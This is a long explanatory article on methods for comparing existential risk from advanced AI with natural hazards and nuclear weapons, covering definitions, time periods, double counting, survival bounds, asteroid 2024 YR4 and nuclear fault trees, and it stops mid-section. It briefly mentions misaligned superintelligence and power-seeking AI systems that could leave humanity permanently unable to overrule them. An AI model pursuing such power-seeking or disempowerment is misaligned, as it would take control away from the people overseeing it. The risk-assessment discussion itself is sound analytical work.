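# Comparing and ranking existential risk from advanced AI against natural hazards and existing weapons

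## What is being compared, and how to state it in the same terms

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Comparisons usually involve three classes of danger. Natural risk comes from processes that humans did not cause, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Existing weapons are the nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional arms that states or groups can already build. Advanced AI is the newest of the three. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses a similar division, with the examples of a supervolcanic eruption, nuclear conflict and a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adopts a definition of superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically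 every field". Here, "conventional weapon risks" covers all existing weapons, although in military usage "conventional" excludes nuclear, biological and chemical arms.

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, hosted by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. They called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics replied that scientists should work on the known harms of AI instead of speculative ones.

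The Statement linked AI with pandemics and nuclear war in the public mind, but it doesn't rank them. It gives no probabilities or dates, and it describes the risk from AI as extinction but the other two risks as "societal-scale", which is much vaguer. Journalists were no more exact. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* listed nuclear war, plagues and asteroid strikes among the things that could wipe out "most or all of the human race", though killing most people and killing everyone are very different outcomes.

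Judging whether AI is the greater threat requires information that the signatories left out. The first step is to specify five things for every row of the comparison: the outcome, the period, the cause, the policy that the estimate assumes, and the kind of probability. If two rows differ in any of these, their figures are not yet comparable.

### Outcome

Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which humanity dies out. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that humanity may survive. In forecasting studies, it often means the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

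Extinction is the easiest outcome to define, but Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why it is too narrow a basis for comparison. Humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, so the concern must be with premature extinction. Several outcomes short of extinction would also destroy a similar amount of value. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed. Greaves adds that some people do not think premature extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because they care little about adding happy lives to the future, but even they are likely to count some of these other outcomes as disasters.

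The wider term is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable catastrophe, irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, and warns that a description of the world at one moment cannot establish that a loss is irreversible. An observer just after a totalitarian takeover, for example, could not tell whether it was permanent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range forecasts, needed a version that people could put numbers on, and settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Jhrosenberg, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the thresholds for collapse: a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million, with either one starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years without a break. This definition is precise,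 but it omits much of what worries people about AI, because it excludes a world in which billions of people live on, in a large economy, under AI systems they can never again overrule.

The choice of outcome affects how the hazards rank. AI could kill everyone, wreck civilization or govern the survivors, while an asteroid could do only the first two, so switching from extinction to existential risk raises the estimate for AI more than the estimate for asteroids. Switching to global catastrophe moves nuclear weapons up the ranking. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022. Superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) placed nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of global catastrophe by 2100 but AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction, so someone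 could support either ranking by quoting only one of these results.

Sources use the same term with different thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, found one definition of global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage and another that starts at 10% of the world's population. With 8 billion people alive, the second threshold is 80 times the first, counted in deaths (illustration). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold near 10% of the population but counts people affected, who need not die. Definitions of extinction also differ. The tournament's organizers set it at fewer than 5,000 survivors. A well-known set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus covers "near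 extinction", a fall in population of at least 95% within 25 years, which could leave 400 million people alive (illustration).

### Period

Estimates come per year, per century, or up to a fixed date such as 2100. Converting between them requires the hazard rate, which is the chance that a disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose the hazard rate is p and stays the same. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − p and through a hundred years with probability (1 − p)^100, so the risk over the century is

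P = 1 − (1 − p)^100

and, going the other way, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100). Illustration: a risk of 1 in 1,000 a century is about 1 in 100,000 a year. At that size, dividing by 100 gives practically the same answer. At larger sizes it does not: 1% a year comes to about 63% a century, not 100% (illustration).

The formula suits a state risk, one that builds up for as long as a condition lasts. Asteroid impact is the standard example, since without any effort at deflection, the chance of an impact by 2030 is slightly higher than the chance by 2029. Nuclear arsenals also pose a state risk for as long as they exist. A transition risk comes from going through a change once, such as the first deployment of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in the book *Superintelligence*.

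An annual average is misleading for a transition risk. For example, a hypothetical 10% risk that falls entirely within one decade is about 1% a year during that decade and zero afterwards. Averaged over a century, it becomes about 0.1% a year, which is ten times too low during the dangerous decade and too high for the ninety years after it. It is worse to make the opposite mistake of extending the 1% a year across the whole century, which gives a total risk of 63%, more than six times the true 10%.

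The length of the period can even reverse a ranking. The table is an illustration, with invented numbers.

| Period from today | State risk of 1% a century | Transition risk of 10%, all in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 years | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 9.6% | 10% |
| 2,000 years | 18.2% | 10% |

The transition is a hundred times as dangerous as the standing condition over a decade, but it is less dangerous over two thousand years if the standing condition stays equally strong for that long.

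Uncertainty about dates makes a transition harder to recognize. As an illustration, if the same 10% transition is sure to come but equally likely to fall in any of the next five decades, the expected risk is about 0.2% a year for fifty years. On a chart, that looks just like a mild state risk. The figure is correct as an expectation, but the whole 10% chance of disaster would come from a single transition at an unknown date.

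It is debatable whether AI is a transition risk at all. The invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, but it left a standing danger that rises and falls with geopolitics. Advanced AI could do the same if each new generation of systems brought a fresh chance of losing control. The answer depends largely on self-improving AI, meaning AI that does much of the work of making its more capable successors. If such systems led to superintelligence within a few years, and the result then stayed safe, most of the risk would come during the transition. If progress came in many smaller steps with no safe stopping point, a hazard rate would describe the risk better. An assessor who cannot decide should give two figures for AI, one for the transition and one for the years after it.

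Forecasts with the same end date cover different lengths of time if they were made in different years. A question about events "by 2100" covered 82 years in 2018 and covers 74 in 2026, so an unchanged forecast implies a higher risk per year.

### Assumed policy and kind of probability

Every estimate of a future disaster contains a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that people who overestimate a danger are likely to work harder against it and so make it less likely. Unless an estimate states otherwise, they read it as assuming roughly "business as usual", with people as committed to fighting the risk as they were when the estimate was made. That is a sensible default for a comparison, but it has to apply to every estimate being compared. An asteroid figure that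 assumes no deflection should not be compared with an AI figure that assumes decades of successful safety research, because only the AI figure describes residual risk, the danger that remains after safeguards.

Some estimates are also conditional on a particular event. Hadshar, for example, reports forecasts of extinction that assume artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour) will arrive by 2070. A conditional estimate needs to be converted before it can be compared with an unconditional one. In a hypothetical case where the risk is 6% if AGI arrives and close to zero otherwise, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, the unconditional risk is about 3%.

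The last thing to specify is the kind of probability. A frequency is a rate measured from a record of past events. A credence is how strongly someone believes something, expressed as a probability. Rowe and Beard find that almost all scholars of existential risk accept credences, because frequencies are unavailable where there is no record, while some policy makers in public health still prefer frequencies. Their example of a fully quantified claim is an annual chance of 1 in 10 million of an extinction-level asteroid impact, which converts to about 1 in 100,000 a century (illustration). Only part of this estimate is a frequency. Astronomers and geologists can count impacts, but there are no human extinctions to count, so the step from impact to extinction rests on judgement.

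ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three obstacles to estimating robust probabilities in this field: some events are extremely rare, some developments have no precedent, and some scenarios combine several interacting risks. At least one always applies. For AI, the lack of precedent alone makes the whole figure a credence, or degree of belief. AI still belongs in the comparison, but a table should show which numbers would change if one expert changed her mind.

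How much precision a row needs depends on its use. A cost-benefit analysis requires actual numbers. Rowe and Beard point out that for setting priorities, it may be enough to know that one catastrophe is more probable than another, and for coordination between groups, an agreed upper or lower bound can be enough. A table can therefore include ranges. Rowe and Beard argue that when the upper end of a range stays high, this is a reason to pay more attention to the risk. Policy makers and journalists, however, tend to reduce a range to its midpoint, or to treat a wide one as a sign that nobody knows anything and the matter can wait.

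### Cause, and disasters that belong to two rows

Some risks are hard to classify by cause. Natural pandemics count as natural risk here, while ÓhÉigeartaigh groups them with the dangers linked to human activity, because contact among people, and between people and their environment, does so much to spread them. Either choice is defensible, but someone who takes a total for "natural risk" from one author and a total for "human-made risk" from another may count pandemics twice or leave them out.

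The harder cases have two causes. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen and the pandemic kills a billion people. A forecaster asked about AI and one asked about engineered pandemics would both be right to count it, so adding their estimates would count the same risk twice and make the total too high.

The Metaculus questions mentioned above are a public example of this effect. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) defines a global catastrophe as a fall in world population of at least 10% within five years. In a separate question for each cause, forecasters give the probability that such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to an AI failure, nuclear war or a natural pandemic, for example. In a copy from June 2026, 468 forecasters gave AI 25%. The figure for AI was 28% in a copy from 2025 and 37% in an older one. For nuclear war, 272 forecasters gave 22% in 2025.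 On a question about "other risks", which Tamay (2021) added later, 33 forecasters gave 20.6%.

One reader reported that the shares add up to about 150%. In another tally of the series, the shares are 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 21% for other risks, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change and geoengineering, and 3% for nanotechnology, which add up to 132%.

Double counting is only one possible reason for the excess. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post by the creator of the series, pointed out that two separate catastrophes could happen before 2100, say a nuclear one in 2030 and a biological one in 2060, and the answer to both questions would then be yes. Different people also answer different questions, and a crowd of 468 may not agree with a crowd of 33. The totals alone are not enough to work out how much of the excess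 comes from each source.

Scaling all the shares down until they sum to 100% assumes that every cause takes part in the overlap in proportion to its size, and there is no evidence for that. On the 132% tally, scaling lowers AI's share from 34% to 26% (illustration). Suppose instead that the whole excess of 32 points consists of disasters that AI shares with exactly one other cause. AI's share stays at 34% if we count all of those disasters under AI, but falls to 2% if we count them under the other causes (illustration). The same forecasts can put AI at the top of the list or close to the bottom, depending on an unstated rule for counting shared disasters.

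Assessors should therefore set the rule before they estimate the numbers, and the rule has to define what counts as a cause. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a "but-for" test for nuclear weapons: a disaster counted if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement in the preceding year. Under this test, deaths from a nuclear winter count along with deaths from the blasts. Applied to AI, the test excludes trivial uses, such as a terrorist having a chatbot correct his spelling. Where AI makes a disaster more likely but isn't indispensable, the assessor can attribute only the increase in risk to AI. For illustration, if a group would succeed in 1 attempt in 100 without AI and in 3 in 100 with it, AI is responsible for two thirds of the risk.

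The but-for test does not stop double counting, because an AI-designed pandemic passes it both as an AI risk and as an engineered pandemic. The cleanest fix is to give disasters with both causes their own row. Suppose, for illustration, that AI alone carries a risk of 2%, engineered pandemics without AI 1%, and AI-designed pandemics 0.5%, and that only one of these can happen. The risk involving AI is then 2.5% and the risk involving engineered pandemics is 1.5%, but the total is 3.5%, not the 4% those two figures add up to. Someone deciding about AI uses 2.5%, since those cases would disappear without AI, and someone who wants the overall danger uses 3.5%.

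If the format doesn't allow an extra row, the fallback is to split a disaster between categories. In the prediction-market question *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, a disaster that AI sets off counts half for AI and half for whatever does the main harm to people, so the shares sum to 100%. The drawback is that a half-share, such as half a pandemic, doesn't correspond to anything anyone could prevent.

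Something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself should not get its own row. Toby Ord calls this an existential risk factor, a term that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts. If AI makes a nuclear crisis harder to calm, the figure for nuclear war should be higher, and a second entry under AI would count that increase twice.

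Adding rows up has a small trap of its own. When causes are independent and more than one could strike, the right method is to multiply the chances of survival, so that two risks of 10% make 19% and not 20% (illustration). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same rule in reverse to work out what remains of a total once one part is known:

P(other causes) = 1 − (1 − P(total)) / (1 − P(known cause))

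For illustration, if the total risk is 10% and the known part is 4%, the rest is 6.25%, assuming the two parts are independent. Risks well below 1% can simply be added with little error. The independence assumption is the weak point because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, a world still recovering from nuclear war may be unable to deflect an asteroid.

With all five things fixed, the frame of a comparison might look like this before anyone enters a number:

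| | Asteroid impact | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |
| Period | 2027 to 2100 | 2027 to 2100 | 2027 to 2100; transition and later years separate |
| Cause | The impact and all that follows from it | No disaster without nuclear weapons | No disaster without AI; shared cases in their own row |
| Assumed policy | Present effort at detection and deflection | Present effort at arms control | Present effort at safety and regulation |
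| Kind of probability | Frequency of impacts, credence for extinction | Credence, informed by past crises | Credence |

### Spotting a table that mixes outcomes or periods

Published tables seldom meet this standard, as careful compilers acknowledge. Hadshar put well-known estimates of AI risk side by side and marked the mismatches in footnotes. The row for the death of over 10% of people includes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's figure for power-seeking AI systems doing perhaps $1 trillion of damage by 2070, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's figure for a superintelligence killing a billion people by 2100. The row for extinction by 2100 includes Ord's figure for the loss of humanity's long-term potential by 2120. Readers who skip the footnotes will take the figures in each row as competing estimates of the same event.

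A few checks catch most such cases:

- Look up the definition behind each figure. "Catastrophe", "extinction" and "existential" in the same column are a warning, and so is "near extinction" with hundreds of millions of survivors.
- Write the first and last year next to each number. "By 2070", "by 2100" and "in the next century" are three different periods.
- If two rows differ by a factor of about 100, make sure that one is not annual and the other per century.
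- For the same cause and period, extinction should never be more likely than a global catastrophe. Existential risk can be, because humanity might lose control of its future for good without mass death.
- Compare the total with the rows. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* the text gives about 1.9% for near extinction from all causes, while the updated table has 3.39% for AI alone: the author had refreshed the rows and not the sum.
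- If shares of a single whole exceed 100%, look for shared causes before rescaling anything.
- Search the notes for "if", "given" and "assuming". A figure that presupposes advanced AI, or the absence of any defence, needs converting first.

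## Estimating natural risk from the record

Natural hazards have a long record, unlike existing weapons and advanced AI. Researchers use that record either to estimate how high the risk of extinction could have been, given that humanity is still here, or to count impacts and eruptions and judge how deadly each kind would be.

### The survival bound

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) took the first approach. Nobody can measure the extinction rate of *Homo sapiens* directly, because the species has never gone extinct, and adding up the known hazards would miss any unknown ones. How long humanity has survived reflects all natural hazards, including unidentified ones.

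The derivation assumes a constant hazard rate, m, so the chance of surviving T years is

(1 − m)^T

which for small m is very nearly e^(−mT). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 195,000 years ago, so T is roughly 200,000. If m were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting this long would be below one in a million. If m were 1 in 87,000, it would be 10%. Rearranging the formula gives the highest annual risk that fits a chosen survival chance L:

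m = −ln(L) / T

A record ten times as long therefore lowers the bound tenfold. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 per year at the 10% level. For illustration, the table adds two starting dates in between and converts the annual bounds to bounds per century.

| Record | Years | Highest risk at a 10% survival chance | Highest risk at a one-in-a-million survival chance |
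|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.11% a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% a century) |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.4%) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.2%) |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 (0.011%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

The 10% in the column headings is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000. The chance that the risk is that high also depends on what one believed before looking at the record. People who quote the bounds often omit the 10%. ÓhÉigeartaigh, for example, cites the 1 in 870,000 without it. Readers may then mistake that bound for a rival to the 1 in 14,000, which is 60 times higher. The longer record accounts for a factor of ten in that difference, and the weaker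 standard of proof for a factor of six (illustration).

These figures are also upper bounds, and the true risk may be far lower. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses a published formula, 1/(3n), to estimate the risk per period of a failure that has not happened in n periods. As an illustration, 200,000 years gives about 2 in a million a year, or roughly 0.017% a century. Writing "0.7%" in the natural risk row without "at most" would overstate this estimate by a factor of about 40.

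Since the bound covers all natural hazards at once, it should not be added to separate figures for asteroids and volcanoes.

### Checks against other species

If the bounds are sound, similar species should not die out much faster. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected extinction-rate estimates for mammals, the highest of which is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for a single species. Among human relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions are much rarer, at about one every 30 million years even on a generous count of 18 in 541 million years.

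All of these rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year, but the highest mammal estimate is above the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000. That bound relies on the survival of the genus *Homo*, which is weaker evidence about the prospects of any one species, because *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* both died out during those 2 million years. Humans may still be safer than a typical mammal because of their numbers, wide range and varied diet, but 1 in 87,000 is the more defensible figure for general use.

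### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias could make the past look safer than it was. Nobody would be left to observe humanity's extinction, and if science takes a very long time to develop, anyone able to estimate the risk will find a long record of human survival, whatever the true risk was.

To measure the effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step, such as language, writing or science, that early humans had to reach before anyone could study the record. They then recalculated the bounds given that humanity reached this step before going extinct. In three of the four versions they tried, the step comes by chance: at a constant rate, at a rising rate, or as the last of several separate steps. In the fourth, it comes after a fixed time.

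With a single step at a constant rate, the bias is small even if the step would normally take billions of years. The strict bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000. The bias is small because in a very dangerous world, the few lineages that develop science must do so unusually early. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million, the lineages that develop science before going extinct take about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would see a much shorter record than ours.

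The fixed-time version removes this protection. If science cannot appear before 195,000 years have passed, every lineage that develops it will have survived at least that long, so only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record count as evidence. Versions with many steps come close to the same result. In the multi-step version, a record like ours would be typical at a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year only with at least 16 steps. With 16 steps, the chance of science appearing within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion.

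Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such confidence about the timing is unrealistic. They point to artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. That evidence is suggestive at best, because art is much weaker evidence than fossil dating. The mammal data are a better defence, since the extinction rates of other species depend little on whether humans survived to study them.

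### Counting impacts and eruptions

The second method multiplies how often an event happens by the chance, largely a matter of judgement, that it would kill everyone. For the first number, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list these average intervals:

| Event | Average interval in years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, at least 1 km across | 500,000 |
| Asteroid impact, at least 5 km across | 6 million |
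| Super-eruption, over 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 or 1.1 million, depending on the study |
| Flood basalt (vast lava flows) | 32 million |
| Supernova | 100 million |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million |

Without the smaller asteroids and the super-eruptions, the total risk from the events in the table is only about 1 in 4.7 million a year, or 0.002% a century, even if each event would certainly kill everyone (illustration). That is well below the tightest survival bound. A total above the bound would mean that someone had overestimated how often the events happen or how deadly they are, or had assumed that people are much more vulnerable today than they used to be.

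Super-eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, so modern humans have survived about twelve (illustration). The extinction risk from these eruptions stays within the 1 in 87,000 bound only if no more than about one in five would wipe out humanity (illustration). The largest was Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, contrary to an earlier view that it nearly wiped out humanity. Baum also cites climate modelling in which the inhabited parts of Africa cooled by less than 4°C. Geologists are unsure how often eruptions of that size happen. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a range from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million, and adds that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause extinction.

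Asteroids are more predictable than volcanoes, because astronomers can find them individually and calculate their paths. The long-run frequency of impacts by asteroids over 1 km is about 1 in 5,000 per century (an illustrative figure). ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that astronomers have calculated the paths of 95% of asteroids that large, and cites Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 120,000 for such an impact in the coming century. Most of the difference comes from ruling out known asteroids. If the 95% with known paths will all miss Earth, about a twentieth of the original risk remains. Surveys cannot rule out volcanic eruptions in this way.

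The 1 in 120,000 figure is the chance of an impact, not of extinction. An asteroid 1 km across may not cause even a global catastrophe. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, at the time of the last great mass extinction, was about 10 km across, and some scholars believe that part of humanity would survive a similar impact.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how observation resolves an impact probability. A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid on 27 December 2024. By late January, its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the probability then rose to 2.3% and, on 18 February, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or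 larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after, and 0.004% before the end of the month.

The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth changed because astronomers learned more about its orbit, not because the asteroid changed course. At first they knew the orbit only roughly, and Earth lay within the range of places the asteroid might be on the possible impact date. For illustration, if those places formed a line 100 Earth-widths long, all equally likely, Earth would take up 1% of it. If better observations shortened the line to 33 Earth-widths and Earth was still on it, the probability would rise to 3%. If further observations shortened the line so that Earth was no longer on it, the probability would drop to zero. The Planetary Society's chief scientist told the public at the time that a rise followed by a sudden fall is common, according to Discover's *Asteroid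 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*.

A lunar impact remained possible for another year, and its estimated probability reached 4.3%. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact as well. The asteroid should pass 21,200 km from the Moon and poses no significant risk to Earth for at least the next century.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was never an existential threat, even when its estimated chance of hitting Earth was 3.1%. It is about 60 metres across, and Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* compares the force of an impact to several atomic bombs, enough to devastate one city. Objects the size of a football field strike Earth about every 2,000 years, according to FOX Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032*, so humans have probably lived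 through around a hundred such impacts (an illustrative estimate). A small asteroid could do worldwide harm only indirectly, if a government mistook the explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction. A government is unlikely to make that mistake about an asteroid whose arrival date is known.

### Where the bound stops applying

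The bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Baum's main objection is that risk also depends on who is exposed to a hazard and how vulnerable they are, and these have changed even though the hazards haven't. Early humans had no power grids or global food trade to lose. A solar storm like the one in 1859, which disrupted telegraph systems, would have done almost no harm for most of human history, but one today might cause trillions of dollars in damage. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years.

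This objection is weaker for extinction than it first seems. A power failure can ruin an economy without killing every farmer, and there are now billions of people, spread much more widely than before. Baum has to imagine a future population with no subsistence farmers to show how a collapse might cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also point out that the change in risk would have to be large. For a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14 on their loosest bound, or 870 on their tightest. Most of the danger would then come from modern conditions, so whether it belongs in the natural row is debatable.

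Such a change is most plausible for pandemics. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that earlier analyses put too much trust in the historical record, which is a biased sample of a risk that changes over time. Baum takes up this argument, noting that a disease that wiped out an isolated group in the distant past might have left no trace, while the same disease today could spread worldwide. Modern medicine lowers the risk, but nobody knows whether it outweighs the effect of global travel.

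Existing estimates of extinction from natural pandemics are low. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (2022) cites a median estimate of 0.05% by 2100 from a 2008 survey of conference participants, and Ord's estimate of 0.01% for existential risk over the next century. The survey figure for pandemics alone is above the tightest bound for all natural hazards but below the 0.11% bound. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. It makes sense to give pandemics their own row and state how much worse modern conditions are assumed to make them. For illustration, if disease accounted for the whole annual bound of 1 in 87,000 and modern travel had made it ten times as dangerous, the risk would be about 1.1% a century.

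Permanent collapse is a bigger gap in the record. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old. As an illustration, applying the survival formula to that period at the 10% level allows a risk of up to 2.3% a century, and applying it to the 200 years of industrial society allows up to 68%. Survivorship bias is also much worse here, because an advanced civilization cannot have an unrecovered collapse in its past. Smaller and more frequent disasters may be enough to cause a collapse, so natural existential risk could be well above natural extinction risk. How far above depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord think they very probably would, while Baum and his co-authors have been less optimistic.

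### Technologies without a long record

The same formula rules out almost nothing for a technology younger than a century. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and humanity's survival over that time is compatible, at the 10% level, with an annual extinction risk of up to 2.8%, or 94% a century (illustration). Baum applies his 1/(3n) formula to 77 years of nuclear weapons and gets about 4 in 1,000 a year, three orders of magnitude above his figure for natural risk. That gap comes entirely from the dates, because the formula gives the same result for anything invented in 1945, even something harmless.

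A missing bound therefore leaves room for a high risk but is not evidence of one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but concede that this part of their case relies far more on speculation. For superintelligence, which nobody has built, T is zero. We were certain to survive it so far whatever the risk, so our survival is no evidence of how large the risk is.

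## Estimating risk from existing weapons

The record of nuclear weapons is too short to yield a useful survival bound, so an assessor has to build the estimate from parts. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided the path to extinction into three links:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe grows to world scale, and e is the chance that a world-scale catastrophe ends humanity. The extinction risk is the product of the three, so halving any one of them halves the risk. For illustration, if the chance of nuclear war this century is 20%, the chance that the war becomes a global catastrophe is 30%, and the chance that such a catastrophe ends humanity is 1 in 1,000, the risk is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000.

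Both g and e are conditional probabilities, which is easy to forget. As an illustration, suppose nine in ten global catastrophes caused by nuclear war barely qualify as global and carry no risk of extinction, while the tenth is far larger and carries a 1 in 1,000 risk. Then e is 1 in 10,000, but someone who considers only the typical catastrophe will estimate it as zero.

Howes points out in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* that the number of links is also arbitrary. Splitting a link into smaller steps should leave the product unchanged, but people tend to give each new step a moderate-looking probability. For example, three links of 50% each give 12.5%, while six give 1.6%. A simple check is to merge two neighbouring links, estimate the merged link directly and see whether the overall result changes.

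The risk from each route to disaster has to be estimated separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two routes for nuclear war. In one, a faulty warning system leads a government to launch, smoke from the fires darkens the sky, and humanity starves. In the other, a conventional war turns nuclear, civilization collapses and never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could have avoided kills the survivors. An estimate that covers only the first route will understate existential risk.

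### How a nuclear war starts

Governments have used nuclear weapons in war in one of the last 82 calendar years, 1945, which gives an illustrative base rate of about 1.2% a year. Applying the survival formula to the 81 years since then without nuclear use gives an illustrative upper bound of 2.8% a year. In January 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 29% chance of a nuclear detonation as an act of war before 2050, or 1.3% a year. They already knew the base rate, so their agreement with it is weak confirmation. The single case is also a poor model for the future, because in 1945 the United States was the only nuclear power and Japan could not retaliate.

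Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. On 9 November 1979, a training program running on a live US warning computer showed a massive Soviet attack, and officers stood down after radars and satellites showed no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, though no independent sensor could confirm this in time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at ships harassing his vessel, but a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. That account rests mainly on one crew member's recollection.

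Pessimists count how often these incidents came close to nuclear war, while optimists note that the checks held every time. The record can narrow the dispute a little. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious incident happens per decade. If each had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through eight of them would be 0.4%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 43%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the most alarming reading of near misses, but it is consistent with a risk of about 1% a year.

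A fault tree does the same job in more detail. It starts from the failure of interest, such as a launch in response to a false alarm, and works down to the smaller failures that could lead to it. Analysts multiply the conditional probabilities of failures that must all occur, and combine failures as alternatives when any one would be enough. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a tree of this kind in 2013 for false alarms between the United States and Russia, with separate branches for calm periods and crises.

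An illustration with invented numbers shows why that separation matters. A false alarm serious enough to reach a head of government occurs once in ten years, and one in ten such alarms stays unresolved until the deadline for a decision. In a crisis, leaders would then launch half the time, and in calm periods one time in a hundred. If crises take up 5% of the time, the total is

0.1 × 0.1 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.000345

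or about 0.03% a year. Crises account for nearly three quarters of that, although they take up a twentieth of the time. Averaging the inputs over calm and tense years in advance would hide this.

Multiplying the probabilities in a fault tree as if the failures were independent gives too low a result when they share a cause. For example, a cyberattack might set off the alarm and also cut the telephone line that officers would use to check it. A fault tree also covers only its own top event. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's tree leaves out deliberate first use and escalation from a conventional war, so its result is one component of c and isn't directly comparable with the 1.2% base rate, which includes every kind of nuclear use.

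### How far it would grow

Most imaginable nuclear wars would kill far fewer than 10% of humanity through blast, heat and radiation alone. The total death toll would depend on how many warheads the combatants fire, what they hit, and how much the war disrupts the climate and food supply.

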